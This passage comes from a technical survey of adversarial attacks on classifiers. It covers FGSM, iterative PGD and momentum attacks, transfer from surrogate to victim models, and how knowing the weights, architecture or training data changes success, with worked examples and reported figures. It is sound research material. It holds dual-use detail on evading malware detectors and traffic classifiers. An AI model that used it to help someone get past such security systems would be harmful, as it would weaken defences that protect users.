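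Moving each feature by $\varepsilon$ along these signs lowers A's score by $2\varepsilon$, raises B's by $2\varepsilon$ and leaves C's unchanged. The margin of A over B is therefore $0.3 - 4\varepsilon$, and the prediction changes to B once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.075.

For the step aimed at C, the gradient of the loss for C is about (2.31, 1.28, −2.17, −1.41). The minus sign in the formula reverses it, so the features move in the directions (−, −, +, +). A and B each lose $4\varepsilon$, and C gains $4\varepsilon$. The margin of A over C starts at 1.6 and shrinks to $1.6 - 8\varepsilon$, so the attack needs $\varepsilon$ above 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, the scores come out as follows:

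| | Source input | After the untargeted step | After the step aimed at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features** | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) |
| **Score for A** | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| **Score for B** | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| **Score for C** | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Prediction** | A | B | A |

The untargeted attack succeeds, but the targeted one fails because C's initial margin was too large, even though the targeted step reduced its margin twice as fast.

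No perturbation within this budget could have reached C. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the best perturbation for a two-class linear model, which moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the difference between the two classes' weights for that feature. For A and C, this rule gives (−, −, +, +), which is the FGSM step. For A and B, it gives the untargeted step. On a deep network, FGSM is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation.

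### The least likely class and label leaking

ImageNet has so many similar classes that untargeted attacks often cause dull errors, such as taking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wanted more interesting ones, and so they aimed at whichever class the network considered least likely for the image:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_k\, p_k .$$

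In the three-class example this would be C, and for a photograph of a dog it might be "airplane". Their attack took many steps, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* also tests a one-step version, which is the targeted formula with $t = y_{LL}$.

With a budget of 16/255, the one-step version reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 78.4% on unmodified images to 29.5%. Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, so this drop does not show that the network chose the least likely class.

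The least-likely-class step is also used in adversarial training, a defence in which developers add adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 88.7% of the images that FGSM had perturbed with a budget of 8/255, but only 76.6% of unmodified images.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" uses the term label leaking for a network learning to read an image's true label from the perturbation. A network can learn this because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. When the network was trained and tested with the least-likely-class step instead, accuracy was 77.3% on unmodified images and 73.4% on perturbed ones, with no sign of label leaking.

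Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction. This changes the perturbation only for images the network misclassifies, because otherwise the two labels are the same. For those images, using the true label would give the network information it did not have, which is how accuracy on perturbed images can rise above accuracy on unmodified ones.

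Withholding the true label from the attack may not always prevent a model from being more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports this effect even when the attack did not use true labels. It suggests that training had curved the loss surface around each image, so that for small perturbation budgets a step in the direction of the gradient lowered the loss.

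Later work found a more severe version of the problem. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with a variant of FGSM. After training, it classified 76.6% of FGSM images correctly but none of the images from a stronger, ten-step attack, so testing it only with FGSM would have made it look robust. They found that the one-step perturbations contained a pattern specific to each class, and that the network had learned to rely on it.

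### What a single step gives up

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the source input, and then moves every feature by the full budget. If brightening a pixel raises the loss for the first 0.02 and lowers it after that, a step of 0.1 overshoots, and FGSM can't correct for this. The right direction for one pixel may also depend on how much the others have changed.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

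$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_n, y)\big)\Big).$$

Clipping moves any feature that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the nearest edge of the allowed range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularized the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget.

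A targeted version of FGSM or I-FGSM uses the target's label and subtracts each step instead of adding it. For a budget of 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of 1/255. On one Inception v3 network, FGSM caused errors on 65% of the images, I-FGSM on 78%, and the iterative attack towards the least likely class on nearly all.

The random start lets an attacker try again from a different point if one run fails. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were closely bunched, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies only on gradients is unlikely to find a perturbation with a much higher loss.

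Taking more steps helps only if the steps are large enough. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, found that PGD with ten steps of 0.01 was weaker than a single FGSM step, but became stronger than FGSM once the steps reached 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a feature by at most 0.10, which leaves at least two-thirds of a 0.30 budget unused.

Researchers still use FGSM as a quick baseline, as *Evasion Attacks* (2026) does, and treat PGD as the stronger test when they have the model's weights. A gray-box attacker has only the surrogate's weights. Against an unseen victim model, a single step can work better than many steps, as it did against the malware detector in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026).

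## Why does a perturbation computed on one model fool another?

A gray-box attacker runs FGSM on the surrogate and submits the result to a model with different weights. The linear approximation behind the FGSM step also predicts how the victim will respond. Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's loss gradient at the source input and $g$ the victim's. FGSM moves feature $i$ by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)$, so the victim's loss changes by about

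$$\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i .$$

Perturbing feature $i$ changes the victim's loss by $\varepsilon|g_i|$, raising it if the two gradients agree in sign on that feature and lowering it if they disagree. An attacker with the victim's weights would get every sign right and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter, so errors in its magnitude don't weaken the attack. The attacker needs the right signs on the features where the victim's gradient is largest.

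The three-class linear classifier from the FGSM example can serve as a surrogate. Its untargeted step had the signs (−, +, −, +) and changed its own prediction from A to B once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.075. Suppose the victim also predicts A, with a margin of 0.32 over B, and that class C is too far behind to matter. If the gradient of the margin over B is (1.2, −0.6, −0.4, −0.8), the step that lowers the margin most has the opposite signs to this gradient.

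| Feature | Gradient of the victim's margin | Surrogate's step | Change in margin | Best step | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | − | −1.2ε | − | −1.2ε |
| 2 | −0.6 | + | −0.6ε | + | −0.6ε |
| 3 | −0.4 | − | +0.4ε | + | −0.4ε |
| 4 | −0.8 | + | −0.8ε | + | −0.8ε |
| **Total** | | | **−2.2ε** | | **−3.0ε** |

The surrogate's step fools the victim once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.32/2.2, or about 0.145. With the victim's weights, the attacker would need only 0.107. For $\varepsilon$ between 0.075 and 0.145, the attack succeeds on the surrogate and fails on the victim.

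The surrogate has one sign wrong, on the feature that affects the victim's output least. If the wrong sign were on the first feature instead, three of the four signs would still be right, but the margin would fall by only 0.6ε and the attacker would need a budget above 0.533.

With many features, a surrogate can get many of the signs wrong and its step will still move the score much more than random noise does. In the earlier linear model with 150,528 features, a step with every sign right moves the score by about 10.5, and random signs typically move it by 0.03. A surrogate with 55% of the signs right and 45% wrong would produce a step with 10% of the full effect. That step would move the score by about 1.05, or about 35 times as much as random signs.

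### Alignment, sensitivity and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the same linear approximation and identify three factors that affect transfer.

Gradient alignment measures how closely the surrogate's gradient points in the same direction as the victim's. For a limit on straight-line distance, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

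$$R = \frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert_2\,\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

This is also the share of the white-box increase in loss that the transferred attack achieves. For FGSM's per-feature limit, the share is the sum over signs divided by $\sum_i|g_i|$, which is 2.2/3.0 or 0.73 in the example. The cosine in the example is higher, about 0.90, because the surrogate's gradient is small on the third feature, where its sign is wrong, but FGSM moves that feature as far as the others.

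The victim's sensitivity, meaning the size of its gradient, caps the effect of any small perturbation. With a per-feature limit, this size is $\sum_i|g_i|$, which is 3.0 in the example. If the victim had the same margin but a gradient half as large, the attacker would need twice the budget, however good the surrogate.

The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss at the attacked point would vary if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a new sample of similar data. If the loss varies widely, the attacker may have found a peak that exists only because of the surrogate's particular training examples, and a victim trained on other examples may not have that peak.

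Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained victims and surrogates on non-overlapping sets of 5,900 images each, without querying the victim, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each type of model, they compared a strongly regularised version with a weakly regularised one. Regularisation is a penalty during training that favours smoother, simpler functions. The strongly regularised models were better surrogates on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. They were also harder to attack as victims, because their gradients were smaller. Attacks tended to transfer better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the victim's. Most of the results also held for Android malware.

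Their neural networks had only two hidden layers, so the advice to choose a simple surrogate may not extend to large vision models. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found that such a network reached only about 15% accuracy on their ten-class photograph task. When they attacked commercial image services using VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers, the 16-layer version worked better than the 11-, 13- and 19-layer versions. But they measured complexity by depth, while the earlier experiments varied regularisation, so both findings can be true.

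### Directions that models share

A perturbation can succeed without closely following the gradient. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the orthogonal directions in which the same source input could be perturbed to fool a model. Orthogonal directions are at right angles to one another, so none is a mixture of the rest.

Under the linear approximation, a perturbation direction raises the loss enough if its cosine with the gradient is at least $\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ depends on how much the loss must rise and how large a step the budget allows. The largest possible number of mutually orthogonal directions that meet this condition is $1/\alpha^2$ rounded down, or the number of features if that is smaller. If a cosine of 0.15 is enough, there can be 44 such directions.

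On handwritten digits, with perturbations limited to a straight-line distance of 5, an average of about 44 directions fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of those also fooled a second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Between convolutional networks, the usual type for images, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

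Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an input must move before a model's prediction changes. For most pairs of models, the points where their predictions changed were closer to each other than to the source input. In one comparison between neural networks, the surrogate's prediction changed after an average distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction, and the victim's changed about 0.32 away from that point. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the input may fall just short on the victim, so Biggio and Roli's advice to use the whole budget makes particular sense for transfer.

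Much of this similarity may come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by computing a perturbation without a model. They averaged the images in each class, then shifted every digit in the direction from its own class's average to another's. On images of 3s and 7s, this reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Any accurate model has to use some of the difference between the classes, so shifting images along that difference can reduce the accuracy of models that have little else in common.

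Perturbations don't always transfer, however. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel alone distinguishes a 3 from a 7, but a quadratic model can multiply the pixels together, and it relied on the pattern. Both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other, whereas more than 60% had transferred on the unaltered digits. The altered dataset is artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

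### The case against taking many steps

The explanation so far uses gradients at the source input. An iterative attack such as I-FGSM or PGD keeps following the surrogate's gradient beyond that point, which makes it stronger against the surrogate but not necessarily against the victim.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare the problem to fitting a model to data. In their terms, FGSM underfits the surrogate, because it assumes that the loss is linear over the whole step. I-FGSM overfits, because each step goes wherever the surrogate's loss rises fastest at that moment, and the attack can end on a peak that the victim doesn't share. They tested both on ImageNet networks, along with a momentum version, MI-FGSM. The figures are untargeted success rates in per cent:

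| Surrogate | Victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Itself (white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 65.6 |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 53.6 |

FGSM beat I-FGSM in ten of the 12 pairings of different, normally trained networks, and Inception v3 was the victim in the other two. The cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the victim, so gradient alignment at the source input can't explain why I-FGSM won with Inception v4 as the surrogate and v3 as the victim but lost when they were swapped. The victim's sensitivity or the shape of the surrogate's loss must also matter.

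*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal. On CIFAR-10 images, PGD reduced the accuracy of the VGG16 surrogate from 98% to about 1%, while FGSM reduced it to 18%. On AlexNet, an older neural network, FGSM did more damage, reducing accuracy from 90% to 77%, while PGD reduced it to 83%. FGSM also did more damage than PGD in all 32 tests on classical classifiers that received hand-designed summaries of the edges in each image. The experiment used one surrogate and no repeated runs, and tested the classifiers on their own training images, so these 32 related tests are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests.

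### FGSM against a random forest

The malware study *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* tests transfer to a very different kind of victim, a random forest. This is a collection of decision trees, each of which classifies an input by comparing particular features with fixed thresholds. A random forest has no useful gradient, so an attacker using FGSM needs a surrogate.

The victim was a forest of 200 trees that classified 88.2% of unmodified programs correctly. The surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's outputs, with an accuracy of 74.0%. Each input consisted of 30 numerical features of a program, such as file size and number of imported functions, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The experiment used 9,693 programs for training and 1,195 for testing, and compared FGSM with ten-step PGD at eight perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.20.

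FGSM did better than PGD at every perturbation budget. Its success rate peaked at 52.9% with a budget of 0.15, while PGD's peaked at 45.2% with a budget of 0.20. The paper attributes the gap to PGD overfitting the surrogate.

These rates count every program the forest got wrong, including the 11.8% it had misclassified before the attack. Comparing accuracy before and after the attack is fairer. At a budget of 0.15, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 47.1% with FGSM and to 56.3% with PGD, so FGSM's lead does not come from counting the earlier errors.

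The overfitting explanation is less well supported than the result it is meant to explain. If PGD had overfitted to the surrogate, it should have beaten FGSM there and lost to it on the forest. The paper gives each attack's success rate on the forest and the ratio of that rate to its success rate on the surrogate. Dividing the first by the second gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, so PGD did no better than FGSM on the surrogate. It is also hard to believe that this rate stays the same for budgets from 0.01 to 0.20, and it contradicts the paper's statement that the rate rises with the budget.

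Perturbation size offers a simpler explanation. Unlike FGSM, PGD can move a feature up in one step and down in the next, and its perturbations here were on average 21% smaller in straight-line distance. Larger perturbations affect a forest more because they cross more thresholds. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that separated 8s from 9s by checking whether one pixel was above 0.002, and an attack that raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the tree's answer. Their forests were easy to fool when an attack altered nearly every pixel, but much harder to fool when it altered only a few features of an Android program.

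The study also used one surrogate, one victim and one random seed. Its significance tests treated the eight budgets as separate observations, although all eight used the same two models. The attack changed lists of features, and nobody turned the altered lists back into working programs.

### Commercial vision services

Mao and colleagues provide broader evidence for single-step attacks. They attacked image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu without knowing their architectures or training data. They started from 200 photographs for each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings, which produced 36,000 adversarial examples.

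A regression separated the effect of the attack from those of the service and the surrogate. For object recognition with ResNet surrogates, FGSM raised the misclassification rate by 7.3 percentage points over a baseline attack, and PGD raised it by 0.3 points. With VGG surrogates, the increases were 20.2 points for FGSM and 4.8 for PGD. FGSM also beat PGD at changing the services' gender classifications, though by a smaller margin.

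The misclassification rate also correlated with a perturbation's Euclidean length (above 0.8), much more strongly than with its largest change to any single value. To check whether size alone could fool the services, Mao and colleagues moved every value in an image up or down by 0.1 at random, without using gradients, and redrew the signs up to 1,000 times until the image fooled the surrogate. The services misclassified between 16.5% (Amazon) and 39.1% (Google) of these images, a higher rate than many of the gradient attacks achieved with the same limit per value.

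A variant of FGSM that adds a random perturbation before its single gradient step did no better than PGD on objects, so taking a single step was not enough by itself. This fits the idea that FGSM gains both from using the whole budget on every pixel and from avoiding the surrogate's peculiarities, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Making many steps transfer

I-FGSM and PGD are the simplest iterative attacks, and the momentum version in the table above transfers much better. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of the gradients and follows its sign:

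$$m_{n+1} = \mu\,m_n + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_n,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x_n,y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{n+1}).$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The number $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep, and $\mu = 0$ gives I-FGSM.

Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient is 3, then 2, then −1, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM brightens the pixel twice and then darkens it. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM brightens it all three times despite the brief reversal in the surrogate's gradient.

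Dong and colleagues set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. In this example, I-FGSM moves the pixel only a third of the way to its limit, while MI-FGSM reaches it. Momentum can therefore make the perturbation larger as well as steadier, so some of MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM may come from size. But MI-FGSM also beat FGSM, which already uses the full budget, in all 12 pairings of normally trained networks, and that part of the gain must come from a better choice of signs.

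Another remedy, DI-FGSM, randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient, for example by resizing and padding it, so that the perturbation can't depend on the surrogate's response to one exact arrangement of pixels. *RobustBlack* (2024) gives rounded, second-hand success rates of about 70% for DI-FGSM and 43% for I-FGSM. It also lists MI-FGSM at more than 70%, which is higher than any single-surrogate transfer result in the original table.

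Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, offer a theory that covers both remedies. They prove an upper limit on how badly an adversarial example can be expected to do on unseen victims. The limit is lower if the example works well on the surrogates, if it lies where their loss is flat, and if the surrogates resemble the victims. Flatness helps because a slightly different model may have a much lower loss at the same point on a narrow peak, while small differences between models matter less on a broad plateau. Taking more steps makes the example work better on the surrogates but can move it to where their loss is less flat. Because the result is only a limit, it can't be used to predict which attack will do better in a particular case.

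An attacker can also average the gradients of several surrogates. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a study of medical images, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report 92.3% transfer for such an ensemble, while every single-surrogate attack, from FGSM to momentum, scored between 80.5% and 81.4%. The ensemble combined every model in the victim's family, apparently including the victim, which would make the 92.3% partly a white-box result. The researchers also had not trained any of the models on the medical images, so the similar scores of the single-surrogate attacks are weak evidence of how those attacks compare against working classifiers.

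### When to use one step and when to use many

There is good evidence for choosing FGSM over I-FGSM or PGD when the victim differs a lot from the surrogate. FGSM outperformed the iterative attacks against the random forest, the classifiers with hand-designed features and the commercial services, and in most pairings of ImageNet networks. This advantage should disappear if the surrogate is nearly identical to the victim, since the iterative attack is stronger when the weights are identical. The similarity required probably depends on what the attacker knows about the victim's architecture and training data.

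If both models are image networks, momentum is the better choice for an untargeted attack. None of the studies that favoured FGSM on forests, hand-designed features or commercial services compared it with momentum or input variation, so they don't show that FGSM is the best attack against those victims. A fair test would give FGSM and the momentum attack the same limit per feature and the same L2 norm. Until someone runs that test, an attacker facing an unfamiliar victim has reason to try both if more than one attempt is possible.

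## How much does each kind of knowledge raise the attacker's success?

Researchers can measure how much a piece of knowledge helps the attacker by running the same attack with and without it. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) introduces a testbed for this, built around three properties: the source of the training data, the model's architecture, and the balance between classes in the data. The attacker either matches the victim on each property or does not, which gives eight cases. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) holds the class balance constant and uses four of them.

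Many experiments don't isolate the effect of each kind of knowledge. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture or the training data usually doesn't know the weights either. If researchers compare that attacker with a white-box one, the drop in success includes the effect of not knowing the weights, which may account for most of it. A fairer baseline is a separately trained surrogate with the victim's architecture and training data, so that only the weights differ.

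### Losing the weights

In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) measured this effect for classifiers that identify the application behind an encrypted internet connection. These classifiers see only the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets, and a censor could use them to block certain applications. The targeted attack pads and delays packets so that the classifier mistakes a blocked application's traffic for that of one particular allowed application. It may increase the amount of data by up to 30% and the duration by up to 50%. A neural network trained using the surrogate's gradients chooses the changes, so the attack is not FGSM.

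Wu and colleagues trained the victims on half of each dataset and the attacker's models on 30%, and used the other 20% for testing. They ran the attack on the surrogate and on a separately trained model with the same architecture. FastFlow is a recurrent network, which reads packets in order, and UniNet is a transformer, which relates every packet to every other.

| Architecture | Dataset | Success on the surrogate (%) | Success on the separate model (%) | Loss (points) |
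|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | VideoPF (video streaming) | 89.2 | 81.8 | 7.4 |
| FastFlow | UTMobileNet (mobile apps) | 91.4 | 85.6 | 5.8 |
| FastFlow | VANT (VPN traffic) | 90.6 | 83.2 | 7.4 |
| UniNet | VideoPF | 93.4 | 82.4 | 11.0 |
| UniNet | UTMobileNet | 92.7 | 81.5 | 11.2 |
| UniNet | VANT | 93.9 | 79.5 | 14.4 |

Even in the worst case, the attack kept about 85% of its success. The two models had different weights and learned from different examples drawn from the same source, and both differences contributed to the loss.

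These figures assume that the attacker sees all 30 packets before changing any of them. When the attacker had to finalize each change as the packet was sent, average success fell from 82.0% to 33.2% on VANT and from 81.8% to 5.6% on UTMobileNet. The lower figures also average over classifiers that decide after fewer packets. Not seeing later packets reduced the attacker's success far more than not having the victim's weights.

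### Losing the architecture

Wu and colleagues also used the UniNet surrogate to attack three other kinds of classifier: FastFlow, a support vector machine called Grad-BP, and GGFAST, which uses simple statistics on packet lengths and directions. The table shows the targeted success rate in per cent.

| Dataset | UniNet victim | FastFlow victim | Grad-BP victim | GGFAST victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
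| VideoPF | 82.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 | 84.2 |
| UTMobileNet | 81.5 | 83.6 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| VANT | 79.5 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 81.8 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, the attack fooled a victim with a different architecture from the surrogate's more often than one with the same architecture. Some of these victims may be easier to fool whatever the surrogate, so it is fairer to keep the victim the same and change the surrogate. Against FastFlow, a FastFlow surrogate did worse than a UniNet surrogate on VideoPF (81.8% against 86.8%), better on UTMobileNet (85.6% against 83.6%) and equally well on VANT. Matching the architecture gave no consistent advantage, but the choice of surrogate could still make a large difference. Against GGFAST on VideoPF, the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time with a UniNet surrogate and 72.6% with a FastFlow surrogate.

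For image classifiers, a matching architecture helps the attacker more. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained surrogates of five architectures on ImageNet and used them to attack separate models of the same five architectures. They used untargeted MI-FGSM, a momentum version of FGSM, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). The victim models classified 70% to 75% of the images correctly before the attack.

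A fully trained surrogate with the victim's architecture reduced the victim's accuracy to between 4.4% and 18.1%, depending on the victim. The four surrogates with other architectures reduced it, on average, to between 16.5% and 29.4%. For each victim, using the wrong architecture therefore left accuracy about 11 to 15 percentage points higher on average. Results varied widely among these surrogates, though. Against SENet18, a ResNet18 surrogate did as well as an SENet18 one (5.5% and 5.6% accuracy), probably because SENet18 is a ResNet with an extra component. A GoogLeNet surrogate reduced SENet18's accuracy only to 21.6%.

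Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on four convolutional networks at once. These perturbations fooled the same four networks 99% to 100% of the time and four transformer-type image classifiers 32.2% to 67.5% of the time. None of the undefended victims was a separately trained convolutional network, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from not knowing the architecture and how much from not knowing the weights.

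An attacker may also be wrong about a model's numerical precision. Small devices often run quantised networks, which store their weights as 8-bit integers instead of full-precision 32-bit numbers. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked 8-bit and full-precision versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, using a larger, full-precision ResNet-50 as the surrogate. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 50.0% for the 8-bit version and from 84.8% to 51.1% for the full-precision one. PGD lowered it to 38.0% and 40.2% respectively. On the two-class task of deciding whether a photograph contains a person, FGSM lowered accuracy by only 12.7 percentage points for the 8-bit network and 11.0 for the full-precision one.

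The surrogate worked equally well whether or not its precision matched the victim's. Huckelberry and colleagues nevertheless call the attack's effectiveness specific to quantised hardware, because rival attacks that use the victim's confidence scores instead of a surrogate do much worse on quantised networks. One of these attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 82.2 points at full precision but by only 5.2 points at 8 bits. The surrogate attack therefore has a larger advantage over its rivals on quantised networks, though it does no more damage to them than to full-precision networks.

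Their attacker also trained its surrogate on the victim's outputs for 50,000 queries, an advantage the other attackers in this section lack. The surrogate matched the victim's predictions on about 83% of inputs. That similarity may be why PGD beat FGSM on CIFAR-10, contrary to the results on less similar victims.

### Losing the training data

The speech-recognition study *TransferBreaker* (2026) nearly isolates how much access to the victim's training data helps the attacker. The victims had been fine-tuned on Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, with a procedure meant to hinder the transfer of attacks. In the first test, the attacker knew the procedure but trained a surrogate on another collection, Multilingual LibriSpeech. In the second, the attacker had a surrogate that was trained on the victim's own data and differed from the victim only in its random seed.

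With the other collection, the attack's four reported scores ranged from 40.7 to 48.9. Using the victim's own data raised each score by 4.4 or 4.5 points, but the attack was still less successful than a white-box attack. The mismatch between the two collections was fairly mild, since both consist of recordings of people reading aloud.

A larger mismatch between the attacker's and the victim's training data lowers success more. Wu and colleagues trained a UniNet victim on mobile traffic and the attack on either streaming or VPN traffic. Targeted success was 81.5% when the attacker also had mobile traffic, but fell to 48.5% with streaming data and 42.1% with VPN data. Untargeted success fell less, from 89.2% to 66.2% and 63.4%. The attacker apparently doesn't need the victim's exact examples, but data from a different environment works much less well.

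The size of the perturbation may also matter. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), the victim predicted a number instead of a class, and the attacker lacked both the victim's data and its prior, the assumptions a model makes before it sees any data. The attacks worked about as well as white-box attacks at low intensity, but much less well at intensities above 0.3. The experiment changed the data and the prior together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

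### Four dimensions on handwritten digits

In 2018, Suciu and colleagues tested all four dimensions of their FAIL model on the same task. They attacked a small convolutional network that classified 98.95% of MNIST validation digits correctly. They used a targeted attack called JSMA, which, unlike FGSM, makes large changes to only a few pixels. Each row of the table covers 100 attacks.

| Dimension | What the attacker has | Success on the attacker's model (%) | Success on the victim (%) |
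|---|---|---|---|
| None limited | The victim itself | 80 | 80 |
| Features | Images without a 6-pixel frame | 67 | 3 |
| Features | Images without a 3-pixel frame | 86 | 7 |
| Algorithm | A network with one hidden layer fewer | 99 | 10 |
| Algorithm | A network with half the neurons in its fully connected layers | 82 | 20 |
| Instances | 35,000 of the victim's 50,000 examples | 93 | 18 |
| Instances | 80% of the victim's examples plus new ones, 45,000 in all | 90 | 18 |
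| Instances | The same mixture, 50,000 in all | 96 | 19 |
| Leverage | The victim, but control of only 18% of the pixels | 80 | 4 |
| Leverage | The victim, but control of 41% of the pixels | 80 | 34 |
| Leverage | The victim, but control of 62% of the pixels | 80 | 80 |

(The paper appears to swap the two feature settings. It gives the share of pixels removed as 32% for the 3-pixel frame and 62% for the 6-pixel one, but on a 28-by-28 image these are roughly the shares that remain with the 6-pixel and 3-pixel frames respectively. The table follows the arithmetic.)

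The table gives little support for Suciu and colleagues' conclusion that success declines sharply when the attacker has fewer of the victim's training examples. Increasing the number of examples from 35,000 to 50,000 raised success by one point, which could easily be chance with 100 attacks per setting.

The large drop in success, from 80% to 18%, occurs when the attacker uses any surrogate instead of the victim. The experiment did not include a surrogate of the same design trained on the victim's full training set. If such a surrogate would also have scored a little under 20%, most of the drop came from not having the victim's weights. In that case, halving the number of neurons did not lower success further, removing a layer lowered it by perhaps eight to ten points, and hiding features lowered it by somewhat more.

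The leverage results don't have this problem, because the attacker still had the victim's weights. Limiting the attacker to 62% of the pixels made no difference, presumably because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image and the attack rarely had to change the border. The attack almost always failed when the attacker could change only 18% of the pixels.

The attack's success on the attacker's surrogate was a poor guide to its success on the victim. When the surrogate was missing a layer, 99% of the attacks worked on the surrogate but only 10% worked on the victim. An earlier study of JSMA had reported transfer above 80%. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how that study built the attacker's training set, which made the surrogate more similar to the victim.

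### Losing several kinds of knowledge at once

*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* compares attackers who know progressively less about SHIELD, a defence in which four ResNet-50 v2 networks vote on each image after a filter has compressed different patches of it by random amounts. In 2019, the researchers attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using 20-step targeted PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255. For each photograph, the target was the class to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability. Without an attack, SHIELD classified 63.3% of the photographs correctly.

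| What the attacker knows | Surrogates | Images put in the target class (%) | SHIELD's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | None needed | 64.3 | 1.7 |
| The architecture and the defence | Four | 0 | 21.4 |
| The architecture and the defence | One | 0 | 30.3 |
| The architecture only | One | 0 | 38.1 |

Without the weights, the attacker could still make the model misclassify images but could no longer choose which class it predicted. A one-step targeted attack from the FGSM family lowered accuracy more than PGD did, but neither attack put any image in the target class. The target was the least likely of a thousand classes, which is very hard to reach, so these results don't rule out success with an easier target.

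Accuracy fell more gradually. With one surrogate, knowing the defence let the attacker lower accuracy by about eight more points, and adding three more surrogates lowered it by another nine. The researchers also tested an attacker who had the real weights of one of the four networks. This attacker reduced SHIELD's accuracy to 20.3%, about as low as an attacker with four surrogates did.

The four networks in SHIELD were all retrained from one pretrained model. Four networks trained from scratch had less similar weights (an average cosine similarity of 0.42 instead of 0.64), and targeted attacks computed on some of them worked less well on the whole group. A victim fine-tuned from a public model may be similarly exposed to attacks computed on that model.

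### Is an exact match the best surrogate?

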